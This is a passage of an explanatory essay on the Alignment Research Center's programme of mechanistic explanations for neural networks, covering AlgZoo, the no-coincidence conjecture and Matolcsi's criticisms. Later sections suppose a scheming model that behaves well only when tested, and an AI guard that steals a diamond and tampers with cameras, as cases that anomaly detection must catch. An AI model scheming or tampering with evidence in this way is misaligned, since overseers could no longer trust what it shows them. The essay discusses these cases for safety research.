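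neuron 2 becomes M, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M).

For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the pair holds (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.7), then (1.2, 0). The pair's two numbers add up to the running maximum at each step.

Neuron 7 uses this pair to calculate the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same, but leaves the second-to-last number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last. ARC calls these leave-one-out maximums. They are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest.

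ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums, and it is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the task differently. ARC's account covers five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five are approximations, and ARC did not work out how their errors build up.

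The explanation fails ARC's test because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the 95.3%. Sampling is hard to beat even for such a small network. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so an ordinary computer can quickly do 10,000 runs, which give an estimate with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to be as accurate with the same 29 million multiplications. ARC challenged readers to find one, and said it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution to be mostly algorithmic and to combine the study of features with the symmetry methods that worked on the 32-parameter network.

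### Readers' attempts

One reader analyzed neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 in a comment on *AlgZoo*. The reader approximated their values by a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The approximation has an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), though closer to 0.95 on some subsets. The reader said the analysis was far from complete by ARC's standards. It omits large parts of the network, and it breaks ARC's working rule for mechanistic estimates because the approximation was fitted to observed activations.

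Martin Keane found that setting every input except the largest two to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. He also found that the hidden state follows a spiral whose angle encodes a position, and that a smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded by analyzing which ReLUs are active at each step. Once these are known, the network is a product of matrices, which ordinary linear algebra can handle. This is closer to what ARC wants, but the resulting formula takes only the two largest numbers as inputs. The network makes no mistakes when given only those two, so the formula leaves out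 the interference needed to explain an accuracy of 95.3%.

In August 2026 a reader of *returning to arc* claimed to have solved the network completely. According to a summary the reader had an AI model write, the network fails only when two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close together to separate, and adding up these cases gives an accuracy of 0.953019. Sampling gave exactly the same accuracy.

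The two estimates agree too closely to be independent. Even with a million runs, sampling has a typical error of about 0.0002, so its result should differ from the true accuracy in the fourth decimal place. An exact match to six places suggests that the reader sorted the mistakes in one sample into categories and added them up again. This could correctly describe where the network fails, but it would not be a mechanistic estimate. The summary also gives no comparison of error against compute and no results on noisy copies, and the reader has kept the code private. None of these three attempts meets ARC's criterion.

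### Earlier work on small transformers

Before AlgZoo, researchers had tried to account for the behaviour of somewhat larger trained networks, and their results help explain why ARC turned to simpler ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random seeds.

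They found the trade-off between proof length and tightness described earlier, and a reason for it. A short proof replaces part of a network with a simple description plus an error that has no apparent structure. The proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these worst cases compound through the network, even though most of the actual errors may cancel. An estimator that presumes independence can take that cancellation into account.

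Gabriel Wu (2024) had already applied ARC's approach to the same task in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. (A different Wu led the work on random networks.) He wanted to estimate the average probability that a network assigns to the correct answer when its inputs are distinct whole numbers. He found it confusing to separate the explanation π from the estimator G, so he treated them as one object. This matters little for a single network, but the matching sampling principle requires the two to be separate.

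ARC introduced surprise accounting while discussing the work on compact proofs. The method penalizes an explanation for what it leaves unexplained, without requiring a worst-case guarantee. ARC has since applied it in detail to the tiny AlgZoo networks.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton also tested ways to estimate how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be a transformer's top prediction. They used models with one, two and four layers, with random sequences of independently chosen tokens as input. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually find no cases.

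The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which changes the input distribution to make the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is drawn a million times more often than it would be under the original distribution, each draw counts as a millionth of an occurrence. One version used gradients to find tokens that made the target output more likely. Another took a random walk through the possible inputs, favouring those that came closer to producing it.

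The other methods ran the model on ordinary inputs, recorded its internal activations and extrapolated to events that did not occur in those runs. One method split each activation vector into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and paired every first part with every second part. About 65,000 recorded vectors gave more than four billion combinations, some of which might produce the rare output. These methods beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

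This result was disappointing for ARC's approach, although no strictly mechanistic estimator was tested. The extrapolation methods used patterns in sampled activations, which ARC's current rule does not allow. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, so it would not help with a trigger hidden behind a cryptographic hash. ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match any sampling method. If so, they should eventually match importance sampling on ordinary transformers too. According to a summary of a talk by Hilton, the team moved to simpler models after this work, such as random MLPs, and developed the matching sampling principle.

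### Where this stood in 2026

In August 2026 Christiano told a reader of *returning to arc* that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC claims to understand the ten-parameter network fully, but it regards that analysis as fairly traditional interpretability and mainly as a warm-up, because people did it by hand. ARC wants an algorithm that finds exhaustive explanations and still works as networks grow.

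In June 2026, Winer admitted that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. Seven months earlier, ARC had reported substantial progress on the two-layer network, its most developed attempt at such an example.

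## How large and how costly an explanation might be

Despite considerable effort, ARC still cannot explain a 432-parameter network. This may mean little, because its methods are new. But ARC would also fail if no explanation existed, if the only explanations were far longer than the network, or if a short one existed but took far more computation to find than the training did. Any of these would refute the train-and-explain conjecture, and the evidence on each is quite different.

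### Whether every surprise has a reason

ARC bases its belief that explanations exist on an idea from mathematics. Nobody has proved that 3 makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, yet mathematicians are sure that it does. Timothy Gowers explains this confidence by the no-coincidence principle, the idea that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. Nobody has seen any sign of a reason for 3 to be more common than other digits, so presumably it isn't. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence unless something in its structure explained it.

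Gowers's principle is only about whether a reason exists. ARC also believes that the reason, in a suitable formal language, is not much longer than the statement of the fact.

Some coincidences are bound to happen, so the principle needs a threshold, which Hilton sets by the length of the statement. Ten bits can pick out 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true, and nobody should expect a reason for those ten. ARC's claim covers only coincidences that occur much more often than that.

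Some surprising facts in number theory have short explanations. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In a running count, the primes that leave 3 are nearly always ahead, although one would expect the two kinds to be equally common. The primes that leave 1 don't take the lead until 26,861. Roughly, this is because the count that balances evenly includes the squares of primes (at half weight) as well as the primes. Odd squares always leave a remainder of 1, so they make up part of the count on that side, which therefore has fewer primes. Neyman cites this bias as something mathematicians understand but, in 2025, could prove only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

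A reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis can be far shorter than a proof of it. Suppose again that numbers with an even number of prime factors score +1 and the rest score −1. If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the first N of them should add up to around √N, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the total grows essentially no faster than that. The presumption of independence therefore gives a reason to believe the hypothesis that takes only a few lines to state. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of that proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean code, though other proofs may be far shorter.

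The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, also has a short heuristic argument. In September 2026 Weijie Su of OpenAI, working with an AI model, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture was still a long way off.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He finds the principle dubious, though not absurd. He accepts that famous theorems usually have a simple heuristic argument, but he can name exceptions, possibly including Jacobi's theorem on sums of four squares. The theorem states that the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares, counting different orders and signs separately, is eight times the sum of its divisors that are not multiples of 4. For 3,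 this gives 8 × (1 + 3) = 32. ARC's researchers had some arguments for why the theorem should be true, but Matolcsi wasn't convinced that even the simplest was as simple as the theorem itself.

The Hadamard conjecture worries Matolcsi more. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the number of rows has to be a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. When he wrote in 2025, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC had found no simple argument for it.

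If we treat each pair of rows as having an independent chance of agreeing in half its places, and correct for parity, we would expect roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰ Hadamard matrices with 64 rows. Yet one is easy to build. Four copies of a Hadamard matrix, one with its signs reversed, make a Hadamard matrix with twice as many rows, so doubling a single +1 six times gives 64 rows. Large Hadamard matrices therefore exist because of structure. The structures known in 2025 did not cover every multiple of 4, and the smallest size with no known matrix was 668. A heuristic argument for the conjecture would have to identify a structure that is available for every multiple of 4.

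According to Matolcsi, ARC is more or less committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture is either false, or true for a simple reason that everyone has missed. He finds this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. A proof would not necessarily help ARC, since it might be long and give no simple reason. But the case is weaker evidence against ARC than it first seems, because nobody can measure the length of a heuristic argument. Mathematicians have used such arguments for centuries without a formal language for them, and ARC has made creating a general one a low priority.

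### A conjecture about random circuits

Neyman's post replaces the informal principle with a statement that someone could refute. It concerns a reversible circuit C, whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output. C has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and it has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

A typical random circuit would satisfy P only by a very unlikely coincidence. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too, so we should expect about 1,024 such cases. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, the chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

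Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and anybody can see why it has P. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is always something to see. More exactly, there is a fast algorithm V that reads a circuit and an advice string π, such that

- for every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

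V resembles a proof checker but is allowed to make mistakes. A circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* without any visible pattern has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. Nothing distinguishes the circuits of this kind that have P from those that don't. V has to accept the circuits that have P, so it will also accept the others.

This tolerance keeps the conjecture from being implausible. A completed sudoku grid is a short, easily checked certificate that the puzzle has a solution. For large puzzles, nobody knows of an equally short certificate that there is no solution. NP = coNP is the claim that such certificates always exist, for this and every similar problem, and most computer scientists think it is false. The conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if it had 100% in place of 99%, but as stated it is much weaker.

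ARC tried several versions before this one. In the first, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but then V could try a few inputs and needed no advice. ARC also tried counting triangles in random graphs, but there the principle was true for an uninteresting reason.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that ARC generated some small circuits with property P, using a method a commenter had suggested, and that the reason they had it was immediately obvious. This is at most mild encouragement, because the reason is likely to be easier to find in a small circuit. A proof is unlikely. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

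Refuting the conjecture by example is hard too, because anyone who could prove that a particular circuit has property P would usually have found a reason why it does. Neyman points out that a refutation could avoid this problem by showing that every V must miss some circuit, without saying which. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened form of the conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Given that assumption, refuting one of the stronger versions would also refute the weakened one.

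Reversible circuits are also very different from neural networks. The *Heuristic explanations* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists a follow-up by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. A network can replace the random circuit only if its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a strange pattern in them might not be surprising. Ordinary random ReLU networks don't meet this requirement. ReLU never returns a negative number, so two unrelated inputs produce activations that point partly in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between them is about 0.32 after one wide layer and 0.49 after two, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. Subtracting a constant from ReLU, so that its average on Gaussian inputs is zero, removes the overlap. With that change, researchers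 can ask the no-coincidence question about neural networks, which are what ARC wants to explain.

ARC says a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and turn to other research. How much faith it should lose would depend on the refutation. If random circuits had property P fairly often, the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and Hilton says ARC would have to abandon this conjecture, though the informal principle would be unaffected. If the refutation relied on bizarre circuits that gradient descent would never produce, an explanation might still exist for every network anyone trains. ARC would have the most reason to lose faith if the circuits resembled ones that training could produce.

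Even if the conjecture is true, that would not help ARC much either. V only accepts or rejects, whereas ARC needs numerical estimates. Polynomial length also allows π to be as long as the square of the circuit's size, which would be 10²⁴ for a trillion-parameter network. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably still true if the length of π must be proportional to the circuit's size, up to logarithmic factors, and its programme needs something close to this stronger version.

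### Why the size of the model might be enough

The matching sampling principle limits π to a constant multiple of the network's length, partly for practical reasons. The Alignment Research Center wants to learn π by gradient descent alongside the parameters, so each update to π has to be about as quick as an update to the network. The estimator also has to read π, and if π were a thousand times longer than the network, reading it once would take about as long as a thousand forward passes.

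ARC also has a philosophical reason, which is that an object with far more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. Suppose a network has 100 bits of parameters and 150 bits' worth of unrelated surprising properties. A random network would have all of these properties with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ networks of that size, so the expected number with all the properties is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. If such a network exists, the properties are probably related, and an explanation can be shorter if it describes how.

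But this argument limits only the number of surprising properties a network can have, and an explanation's length also depends on how long it takes to explain each one. Jacobi's theorem is a single fact, but Matolcsi worries that the reason for it may be longer than its statement. Christiano's own counterexample from the Game of Life is another such case. The argument limits the length of an explanation only if reasons are short, which is the point in dispute.

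An explanation as big as the model would not help a person understand the network, because nobody can follow a trillion numbers. But ARC wants the explanation for an algorithm to use, and an algorithm can benefit from a string that is as long as the object it describes and adds no information to it. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. The two factors together have as many digits as the number, and in principle they can be worked out from it. Yet they make some questions much easier to answer. To count the numbers below 8,051 that share no factor with it other than 1, we multiply 82 by 96 and get 7,872. Without the factors, we would have to find them or test thousands of numbers.

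Length is therefore a poor test of whether something is an explanation. A copy of the parameters is within ARC's limit but is useless, because the estimator already has them.

### Short descriptions that take too long

AlphaZero has the opposite problem. In the Alignment Research Center's account of its research, Winer describes a short program made up of the rules, the learning algorithm and the random seed, but this program takes too long for an estimator to run. An estimator with a tolerance of 0.01 has time for about 10,000 forward passes. DeepMind trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, or nearly three billion in total, and generating the games took far more computation than training on them.

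So an explanation has to trade length for speed. Winer's series of ever longer and faster programs needs useful programs in the middle, and nobody knows how to write them. Starting from AlphaZero's parameters saved halfway through training would halve the running time, but the saved copy would already be as long as the finished network. A useful intermediate program would need a more compact description of what AlphaZero had learned.

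The same trade-off complicates compression, ARC's most developed idea for the form of π. Any strange property of a network makes a shorter description possible. Suppose a network has 20 bits of parameters and a property that only 1 in 1,024 settings share. About a thousand settings have the property, so "the 613th setting with this property" identifies the network, and the index takes 10 bits instead of 20. But recovering the parameters from this description means testing up to about a million settings one after another. This search would be infeasible with a trillion parameters, so ARC asks for an efficient compression, one that rebuilds the parameters quickly.

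A simple case where this works is a network with two layers of width 256 that have identical weights. An estimator that treats the layers as independent may be badly wrong. The instruction "use the first layer's weights again" supplies the information missing from the estimator, and it shortens the description of the layers from 131,072 weights to 65,536 plus the instruction.

The estimator must then be able to handle the instruction. In ARC's scheme, the estimator works directly on the compressed program, so it needs a method for programs that reuse their parts, as recurrent networks do. ARC therefore thinks an estimator for random recurrent networks would be a major step forward, even though it has no interest in these networks for their own sake.

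An efficient compression can also be useless. Software usually generates a network's initial weights from a short seed, so even an untrained network has a very short description that rebuilds it quickly, but that description doesn't help an estimator. Some rule would have to separate compressions that reveal structure from those that only record how a random number generator works.

The largest gap concerns training. AlphaZero's short program doesn't have to be searched for, because DeepMind's programmers wrote it before training began, but the faster ones would have to be learned. Neyman says he doesn't know whether there would be time for this, though he thinks the direction is worth exploring. ARC therefore has an argument that a compression should exist for its leading candidate for π, but no argument that finding it would be feasible.

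### The cost of the search

In *returning to arc*, Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He separately gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. This second claim is a hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning how the difficulty of each task grows as models get larger.

For models as large as modern ones, a small difference in how fast compute grows with model size makes a large difference in the total. Suppose, as an illustration (these are not ARC's figures), that the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, and the compute needed to find an explanation grows slightly or considerably faster. The table shows how many times as much compute finding the explanation would then take as training.

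| Parameters | Explanation cost grows as N^1.1 | Explanation cost grows as N^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 432 | 1.8 | 21 |
| 10⁹ | 8 | 32,000 |
| 10¹² | 16 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 25 | 10,000,000 |

A factor of 16 would be an alignment tax of 1,600%. A developer might conceivably accept that for one very important model, but no developer could manage a factor of a million. In practice, larger models also train on more data, so it may be fairer to measure growth against the total computation in the training run. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, an exponent of 1.1 gives a factor of about 400.

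As the first row shows, on a network with 432 parameters, a method with an exponent of 1.1 needs less than twice as much compute as one that keeps pace with training. In an experiment this small, nobody would notice the difference among the other inefficiencies of a new program. To see the trend, ARC would have to run the same method on networks of many sizes, which requires a method that works on more than one or two of them.

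### Whether this is a bet on P = NP

Christiano denied a reader's charge that ARC is betting on P = NP. He seems to be right, since whether P = NP wouldn't settle whether ARC can succeed, or the reverse. If P = NP, an algorithm could find in polynomial time any short explanation that an estimator can quickly check. ARC could still fail, because polynomial time could mean the cube of the training time, and because the estimator can't check some of the facts ARC wants to put in π.

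ARC could also succeed if P ≠ NP. Suppose a training algorithm picks two large primes, multiplies them and stores only the product in the network. Recovering the primes from the finished weights requires factoring the product, but an algorithm with access to every step of training can read them directly.

An explanation also doesn't have to solve every hard problem that a network contains. ARC considers a model that behaves catastrophically only if someone shows it the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that no publicly known method can feasibly factor. To describe this behaviour, π has to identify the part of the network that multiplies two inputs and compares the result with the stored number, but it doesn't have to contain the factors. A red team would need the factors to trigger the behaviour, so in this case the search problem is harder for testing than for ARC's approach.

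The objection is stronger against a weaker point in ARC's plan. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and it might reach a network that works without passing through a stage where the reason it works is easy to read. In that case, an algorithm that tracked every step would still have to search for the reason, and that search might not be easy. Its difficulty depends on how gradient descent behaves, and resolving P versus NP would probably not settle the question.

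That question may not stay open for long. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that computer scientists had regarded it since the 1970s as a warm-up for the main problem. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk that AI models had already gone further, but nobody had yet published a solution. General beliefs about which searches are hard have also become less reliable. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that the hardest logical satisfiability problems take exponential time. None of these results shows that explanations take little compute to find, but they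 are a reason not to dismiss ARC's search just because similar searches look hard.

### Costs in a real training pipeline

The train-and-explain conjecture assumes one training run, with the explaining algorithm present from the start. Matolcsi points out that developers instead train real models in two stages. They first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which probably still takes most of the computation, and then post-train it to be a useful assistant. The behaviour ARC cares about mostly develops during post-training, but it relies on mechanisms the model learned during pre-training.

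During pre-training, ARC would therefore have to explain why the model predicts text well, thoroughly enough that a little extra work in post-training could turn the result into an explanation of any particular behaviour. Matolcsi concedes that this might be possible, because pre-training builds abilities general enough for post-training to adapt with little extra training, and perhaps an explanation could be equally general. He still finds the prospect very daunting, because ARC would have to explain everything the model learned from its text before anybody knows which parts will matter.

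The other practical problem is that a laboratory may post-train a base model that it made two years earlier, when no explaining algorithm was running. As Matolcsi understood it, this could be fatal to ARC's plan, and ARC might have to ask the laboratory to train a new model from scratch. The tax would then be well above 100%. Suppose, again as an illustration, that post-training costs a tenth as much as pre-training. A laboratory that had planned to pay only for post-training would now have to pay for pre-training, post-training, and an explanation that costs as much as both together, for a total of 22 times its original budget.

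A laboratory that had kept the seed, the data in their original order and the exact software could instead replay the old run and explain the model as it trained. This would still take as much computation as a new run, but it would explain the model that people were already using. Large runs on parallel hardware are hard to reproduce exactly, however, because tiny differences in rounding build up.

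The estimator has to predict the model together with the program that recognises catastrophes, so it needs an explanation of both. ARC suggests building this detector from several copies of an existing language model that deliberate at length about each output, and running it might take much longer than running the model being explained. Each estimate would then take longer too, because the estimator's time allowance is a multiple of the time for one combined run. If the detector used a model whose training nobody had watched, the laboratory would also have to retrain that model or replay its training.

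## Deciding what the explanation should explain

The computation a search requires also depends on how much the explanation has to cover. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts the no-coincidence principle, thinks this is where ARC's programme is most likely to fail. His 2025 objection starts with the language model GPT-2, which completes "Barack" with "Obama". The two words go together because Barack Obama won an election in 2008, and the causes of that could be traced back indefinitely, but none of this history is inside GPT-2. Anyone explaining the network has to take it as a brute fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training text. Matolcsi calls such a fact an empirical regularity.

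If some facts need no explanation, the search needs a rule for when to stop explaining. With too loose a rule, the algorithm could accept as a brute fact that, in the test data, the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. It would then never discover that the model behaves well only because it is being tested. But a rule that is too strict makes the algorithm use its limited compute on facts that don't matter.

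### Apples and the Moon

Matolcsi illustrates the strict rule with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. The model uses both facts in its decisions but has no theory that connects them. Any explanation of its behaviour has to mention both facts, and by most standards an explanation that derived them from gravity would be better. A search that rewarded such improvements might use up its budget rederiving Newton's laws. ARC's argument that explanations are no harder to find than models does not cover this work, because the model never learned those laws in training.

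Surprise accounting, the Alignment Research Center's own way of scoring explanations, has this problem. The center introduced the method with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" on all 256 settings. Without an explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, lowers the total to about 107 bits. Pointing out that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half explains every output and lowers the total to 23 bits. The search can stop there because the designer chose the top half at random, leaving nothing more to find. For facts that a network has memorised, a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

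This standard allows "Obama" to remain a brute fact, but not the facts about the apple and the Moon. Suppose each of those two facts takes 100 bits to state, and a law of gravity implying both takes 120. The law would cut the total from 200 bits to 120, so a search for the lowest total would favour it. ARC's more lenient criterion for full understanding requires only that the total not exceed the bits of optimization that selected the network. The network had to learn the two facts separately, so training presumably supplied about 200 bits, and a search that stopped at this threshold would not find the law of gravity. But using the threshold requires knowing how many bits training supplied, which ARC could only guess for a network with ten parameters.

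Limiting the search to the model's thinking would require separating that thinking from the model's knowledge of the world, which Matolcsi doubts anyone could do. He also expects a model's thinking to have many features that the model can't explain, just as people can't explain much of their own psychology. A search could use any amount of compute trying to explain those features.

### Spending a limited budget

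In 2025 ARC planned not to specify in advance what the explanation had to cover. A loss function would score explanations partly by the importance of what they explained, and the explaining algorithm would have a compute budget equal to some percentage of the training compute. Gradient descent would first find whatever was easiest to explain and mattered most to the loss. ARC hoped that by the time the budget ran out, the explanation would cover every part of the model that could hide deception. Matolcsi thinks nobody can explain anything interesting without solving capacity allocation, the problem of directing the search's compute to the right facts.

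For this plan to work, the language of explanations would have to treat "Obama follows Barack" almost as an axiom, so that looking further gained nothing. It would also have to make "the model behaves well in tests" easy to break into parts. If the model is scheming, meaning it behaves well now to gain power later, the parts would be that it wants power and that good behaviour in tests helps it get power. Matolcsi knew of no plan for building such a language. ARC could tie the loss to what the model itself understands, which would rule out rederiving Newton. But he doubts that "what the model understands" means anything for the small networks ARC was studying, which only find the second-largest number in a list.

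ARC's other idea was to attach a slow but reliable catastrophe detector to the model and trace the detector's output back to the parts of the model that affect it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi objects that a slow, trusted system may share no intermediate steps with a fast one, as when a chess network picks the same moves as an exhaustive search.

### Tools and other people's goals

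Some of a model's success depends on things outside it. If a model writes Python code and runs it, an explanation of its high score on a set of problems has to include that the Python interpreter works. If the model searches the web, the explanation depends on what is on the web. Nobody can deduce these things from the weights. ARC concluded that an explanation need only contain as much about the outside world as the model does. Matolcsi couldn't see what such an explanation would explain. A model's beliefs about its tools might explain why it expects to do well, but ARC wants to know why it actually does well.

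Other agents make this harder. Most people explain why a shop has food by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking the shelves is their job, without knowing where the shop buys the food or how it gets there. In a world full of agents, there is often no other short explanation. Matolcsi calls these explanations teleological, meaning they appeal to somebody's goal.

Assumptions about an AI system's competence and goals are dangerous if they make up too much of the explanation. Suppose a system guards a diamond in a vault, and the cameras show the diamond. The explanation that the system is competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond accounts for the camera images equally well whether the system protected the diamond or stole it and tampered with the cameras. The same problem arises if the system builds another AI to guard the vault and the explanation assumes that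 the new AI pursues the goal it received.

Goals also make it harder to decide what counts as an anomaly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* points out that when a scheming model betrays its developers, it acts for the same reason as always, to gain power. An explanation in terms of goals would therefore treat the betrayal as normal. A more detailed explanation might catch it, but would also raise false alarms. For example, if a robber attacked the vault with a swarm of tiny robots and the guard fought them off with its own swarm, the diamond would be safe for a reason that had never come up in training.

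ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. If we remove half of an honest guard's actions, the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will still agree with each other. If we remove half of a tamperer's actions, one camera may show the diamond while another does not. This test has trouble with a system that hires people to tamper, because they will either finish the job or not start it. ARC might then remove parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will doctor the second camera", but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. The test also wrongly flags an honest guard whose opponent tampers with cameras, since half of a successful defence leaves some cameras doctored. ARC accepts this weakness.

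### Copying the trade-offs of training

An early reply to Matolcsi was that nobody has to solve capacity allocation by hand, because training already solves it. A language model doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on, so it learns something more general, but it does memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Lowering the loss determined which facts were stored and which were compressed. A well-chosen loss over explanations might lead to the same trade-offs, so that a fact is treated as basic only to the extent that training treated it as basic. On this view "the model acts deceptively" would not be basic, because the model deceives on purpose, for reasons the explanation could include.

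Matolcsi answered that he could see why training produces a useful picture of the world, since it favours simple models that fit the evidence. But nothing in that process removes scheming or draws attention to it. An explaining algorithm would have to explain scheming reliably, even where it doesn't affect the model's performance, without explaining everything else that doesn't affect performance.

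His answer is strongest for plans that don't yet affect what the model does. If a model behaves well in a test because it has worked out that it is being tested, this reasoning helps cause its low loss, so a good explanation of the loss should include it. A plan that will matter only after training contributes nothing to the loss, so an algorithm that searched by the same criteria as training would not be directed toward it.

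ARC had been trying to postpone this question. It chose tasks such as finding the second-largest number partly because they contain no empirical regularities. The network and the task are both algorithms, so how often they agree is a mathematical fact. Wu and colleagues name board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as other settings where people can specify the inputs and the loss formally.

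A reader suggested making safety questions formal in the same way, with one network to generate realistic inputs and another to detect catastrophes. Matolcsi replied that this only moves the problem to the generator, which somebody has to train on real data. The explaining algorithm might then waste compute explaining why the generator produces those inputs. The reader answered that if explaining a network adds little to the compute needed to train it, ARC could explain the generator too. They agreed that this still leaves a network whose behaviour depends on real data.

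One of ARC's researchers at first defended the more limited aim of explaining networks convincingly. The researcher later agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid empirical regularities, because any model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data. The researcher didn't think dealing with these regularities was harder than finding formal explanations, and expected it to be easier to work on once ARC had some of those explanations.

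### Explaining everything except the data

Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026, after returning to ARC. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. This had worried him, because if the value of a queen can be inexplicable, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" can't be too. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, including how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. It allows only facts about data from an unknown source to go unexplained.

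This removes capacity allocation from the search for explanations, because π must capture all the structure the model learned and the estimators handle the rest. It also answers Matolcsi's point about scheming, since a search that covers all the learned structure doesn't need to single out scheming. However, it makes ARC's goal far more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges. If explaining everything is impractical, ARC can no longer treat the difficult parts as empirical regularities.

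The Obama example shows how the new division works. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 95% of the time in some text, and a model gives it a probability of 90%. ARC would learn the 95% from examples, since it is a fact about the text, and would deduce the 90% from the weights, since the model computes it. Together, the two figures explain why the model's loss on that word is low.

Christiano treats tools in the same way, so "When I type an expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result" is a fact about the environment. ARC would represent such facts in the flexible form that machine learning uses and train that representation to make predictions. This answers Matolcsi's question about what is being explained. The explanation is of the model's real accuracy, and it takes the calculator's reliability as given.

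Christiano relies on simplicity to keep "the model always behaves well" from being added as another fact about the data. It would be such a fact if the model only ever received inputs on which it behaves well, as if somebody had drawn inputs at random and discarded the rest. Stating this hypothesis requires a description of the model, so it is about as complicated as the model, and no sensible learning method would adopt it. A fact like "Obama follows Barack" can be represented with very few parameters. Christiano wants a long list of such simple facts from which ARC can deduce the model's performance. He concedes that sometimes no simpler explanation exists, as when the data are the values of a random function. But a model that could be misaligned must contain machinery for planning, memory and inference, and he thinks the behaviour of such a model has a deeper explanation.

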